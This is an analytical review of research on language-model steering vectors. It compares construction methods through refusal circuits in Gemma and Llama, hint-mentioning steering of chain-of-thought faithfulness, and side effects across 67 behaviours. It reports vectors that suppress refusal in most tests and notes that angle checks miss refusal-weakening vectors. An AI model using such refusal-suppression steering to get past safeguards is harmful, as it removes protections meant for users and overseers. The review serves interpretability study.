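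Similar scores may not show that the two vectors are equivalent, because two vectors that barely steer the model would also score similarly. Reversing the sign of a principal component should reverse its effect. If the signs were arbitrary, about half of the ten comparisons should have shown the two vectors pushing the model in opposite directions, but none showed a large difference. Unless the researchers chose each sign by its effect, weak steering is the more likely explanation.

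### Three refusal vectors and one circuit

A better test is to trace what each vector does inside the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha did this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model, they built three vectors at the same layer: a mean difference, a vector trained with a likelihood objective and one trained on preferences. Within each model, the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, which is above chance but far below the similarity between CAA and its close variants.

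A circuit is a small part of a model's internal wiring that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Since the residual stream links them, one can draw a connection from every attention head or feedforward step to every later one. Gemma 2 2B has 8,790 such connections from the steered layer onwards, and Llama 3.2 3B has 124,441. Cheng and colleagues found the circuit for each vector as follows:

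1. At each position in an answer, take the token that the steered model prefers and the one that the unsteered model prefers. Let m be the first token's logit minus the second's.
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in m. This is the change that steering makes to the signal on that connection, multiplied by how sensitive m is to the signal.
3. Keep the connections with the highest scores, and drop any that do not lie on a path from the steered layer to the output.
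4. Steer the model again, but reset every other connection to its unsteered value, and measure how much of the effect remains.

The share that remains is

share = (m with the circuit only − m unsteered) / (m fully steered − m unsteered)

If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with the circuit alone, the circuit reproduces 8.5/10, or 85%, of steering's effect on m. A circuit had to reach 85% to be accepted. With the mean-difference vector, about 10% of the connections were enough in Gemma and 11% in Llama.

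The researchers measured overlap as the share of the smaller circuit's connections that also appeared in the larger one. Smaller and larger circuits from different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. Measuring against the smaller circuit makes a high overlap easier to reach, but chance can't explain an overlap this high. The largest circuits in the Gemma comparison covered 13.7% of all connections, so a random circuit of that size would contain about 13.7% of a smaller one.

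Swapping the circuits tested whether they also work in the same way, which overlap alone doesn't prove. Steering with one vector while leaving only another vector's circuit active preserved most of the effect for every combination. Random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10% of it.

This is good evidence that the three vectors act through largely the same connections. It is weaker evidence that the three methods arrive at the same result independently, because the other two vectors were trained partly on answers the model gave while steered with the mean-difference vector, and so were partly trained to imitate it.

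The comparison also lacks a vector for a different behaviour, such as formality or sentiment, which would have shown how much of the overlap is specific to refusal. Some connections may matter for almost any vector at that layer, and comparing against random circuits can't detect this. So far the finding covers one behaviour and one layer in each of two small models. The researchers also studied Qwen 3 8B, but only with the mean-difference vector.

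Two vectors could have exactly the same circuit and still differ in strength, because the share above is relative to each vector's own full effect. The three vectors in this study happened to be about equally strong, suppressing refusal in 80% to 85% of tests and inducing it in 97% to 100%. Bao, by contrast, found that a preference-trained vector controlled refusal far better than a mean difference did.

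The choice of layer may explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues searched for the layer and token position where the mean difference worked best, then trained the other vectors at that layer. Wu and colleagues found large gaps between methods on other concepts.

The circuits are even weaker evidence about side effects. At each position, m compares only two tokens, so it can miss a loss of accuracy or a change of tone. The test also resets the connections outside the circuit, and some side effects may depend on those connections. Two vectors could therefore share a circuit for refusal and still differ in how much they damage the rest of the answer.

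### Four ways to make a model mention a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared construction methods by their effect on behaviour. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned it. They built vectors to raise that rate in four ways:

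- The mean difference between the model's own responses that mentioned the hint and those that did not.
- The mean difference between ready-made texts that mention the hint and texts that ignore it.
- Gradient descent towards answers that mention the specific hint.
- Gradient descent towards one general sentence about considering the hints in the problem.

Every vector was scaled to the same length, and all four were added at the same layer in each setting. This removes two common causes of unfair comparisons.

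In Gemma 3 12B, all four methods raised the rate on MMLU questions by 24 to 28 percentage points. The 90% interval for the first method was about ±7 points, so moderate differences between the methods remain possible. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, none of the methods had a reliable effect on MMLU, so we can't use their similar results there to judge whether the vectors are equivalent.

The test questions mattered much more than the recipe. These are the results for the first method in Gemma 3 12B, with the Stanford hint:

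| Test | Started mentioning the hint | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 10 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 15 |

On GPQA, steering changed many responses, some in the intended direction and some in the opposite one, as an untargeted disturbance also would. On MMLU, nearly all the changes were in the intended direction. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of each effect depends on the vector's direction. The steered layers also differ between the datasets, so the questions alone may not explain the gap in results.

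The researchers then tested vectors in settings other than the ones they were built for. When the hint differed, a vector's effect correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the vector built for the test setting, but at only 0.11 with its own effect in its original setting. When the dataset differed, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22.

The high figures are somewhat inflated because both measurements used the same test questions. With separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets, although the smaller samples also add noise. The pattern agrees with what Braun and colleagues found for prompt types. A 20-point gap between two papers could therefore come entirely from their test sets.

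Nguyen and colleagues also found that the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean differences, with cosine similarities within 0.04 of zero, and concluded that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction. But they measured these angles on GPQA, where the first method's effect was 6 points with a 90% interval of ±9. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because both vectors may have had no effect on GPQA.

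Their vector from BBH is a more convincing case. It had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the vector from MMLU, yet it also made the model mention the hint more often on MMLU. But the two vectors came from different layers, 3 and 10, which makes their cosine similarity hard to interpret.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

If cosine similarity reliably showed what vectors do, it would also predict their side effects. Ong and colleagues tested this with 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to using humour, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They then steered with each vector at five strengths, and an LLM judge scored the answers for all 67 behaviours.

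Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The median significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, over the full range of steering strengths that left the text coherent.

The next table shows how much of the variation in these effects could be predicted from the angle between two behaviours' vectors, for behaviours left out of the fit. The adjusted versions correct for the directions in which activations vary most.

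| Model | Cosine similarity | Best version, adjusted or not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 19% |

The second column is generous because the researchers picked the best version for each model after seeing the results.

The predictions are poor partly because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs in this way, so a prediction from cosine similarity alone must be wrong in one direction.

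Vectors with low similarity to the refusal direction were not necessarily safe. Vectors closer to that direction did not increase refusal more, so checking a new vector's angle to it would not show whether the vector weakens refusal.

Two vectors can share side effects without being equivalent. A single pattern, whether answers were long and elaborate or short, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Vectors for different behaviours can therefore get similar scores on a benchmark that rewards detail.

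Ong and colleagues predicted side effects somewhat better by estimating what later layers do to a vector v. Using only unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts activations four or five layers later, and a linear probe r for each behaviour. The predicted side effect is the dot product of W·v and r. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The sign was right for 68% to 78% of the largest predicted effects, compared with 66% to 75% for cosine similarity, a difference within the noise.

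All the vectors in this study were mean differences for different behaviours, so it doesn't directly compare construction methods. Two vectors for the same behaviour with a cosine similarity of 0.9 may well have nearly the same side effects. But the results are a reason not to infer from a moderate or low similarity, such as the 0.10 to 0.42 between the refusal vectors, that two vectors are equivalent or that they aren't. Repeating the measurement with several construction methods for each behaviour, at strengths that change the target behaviour equally, would show whether their side effects also match.
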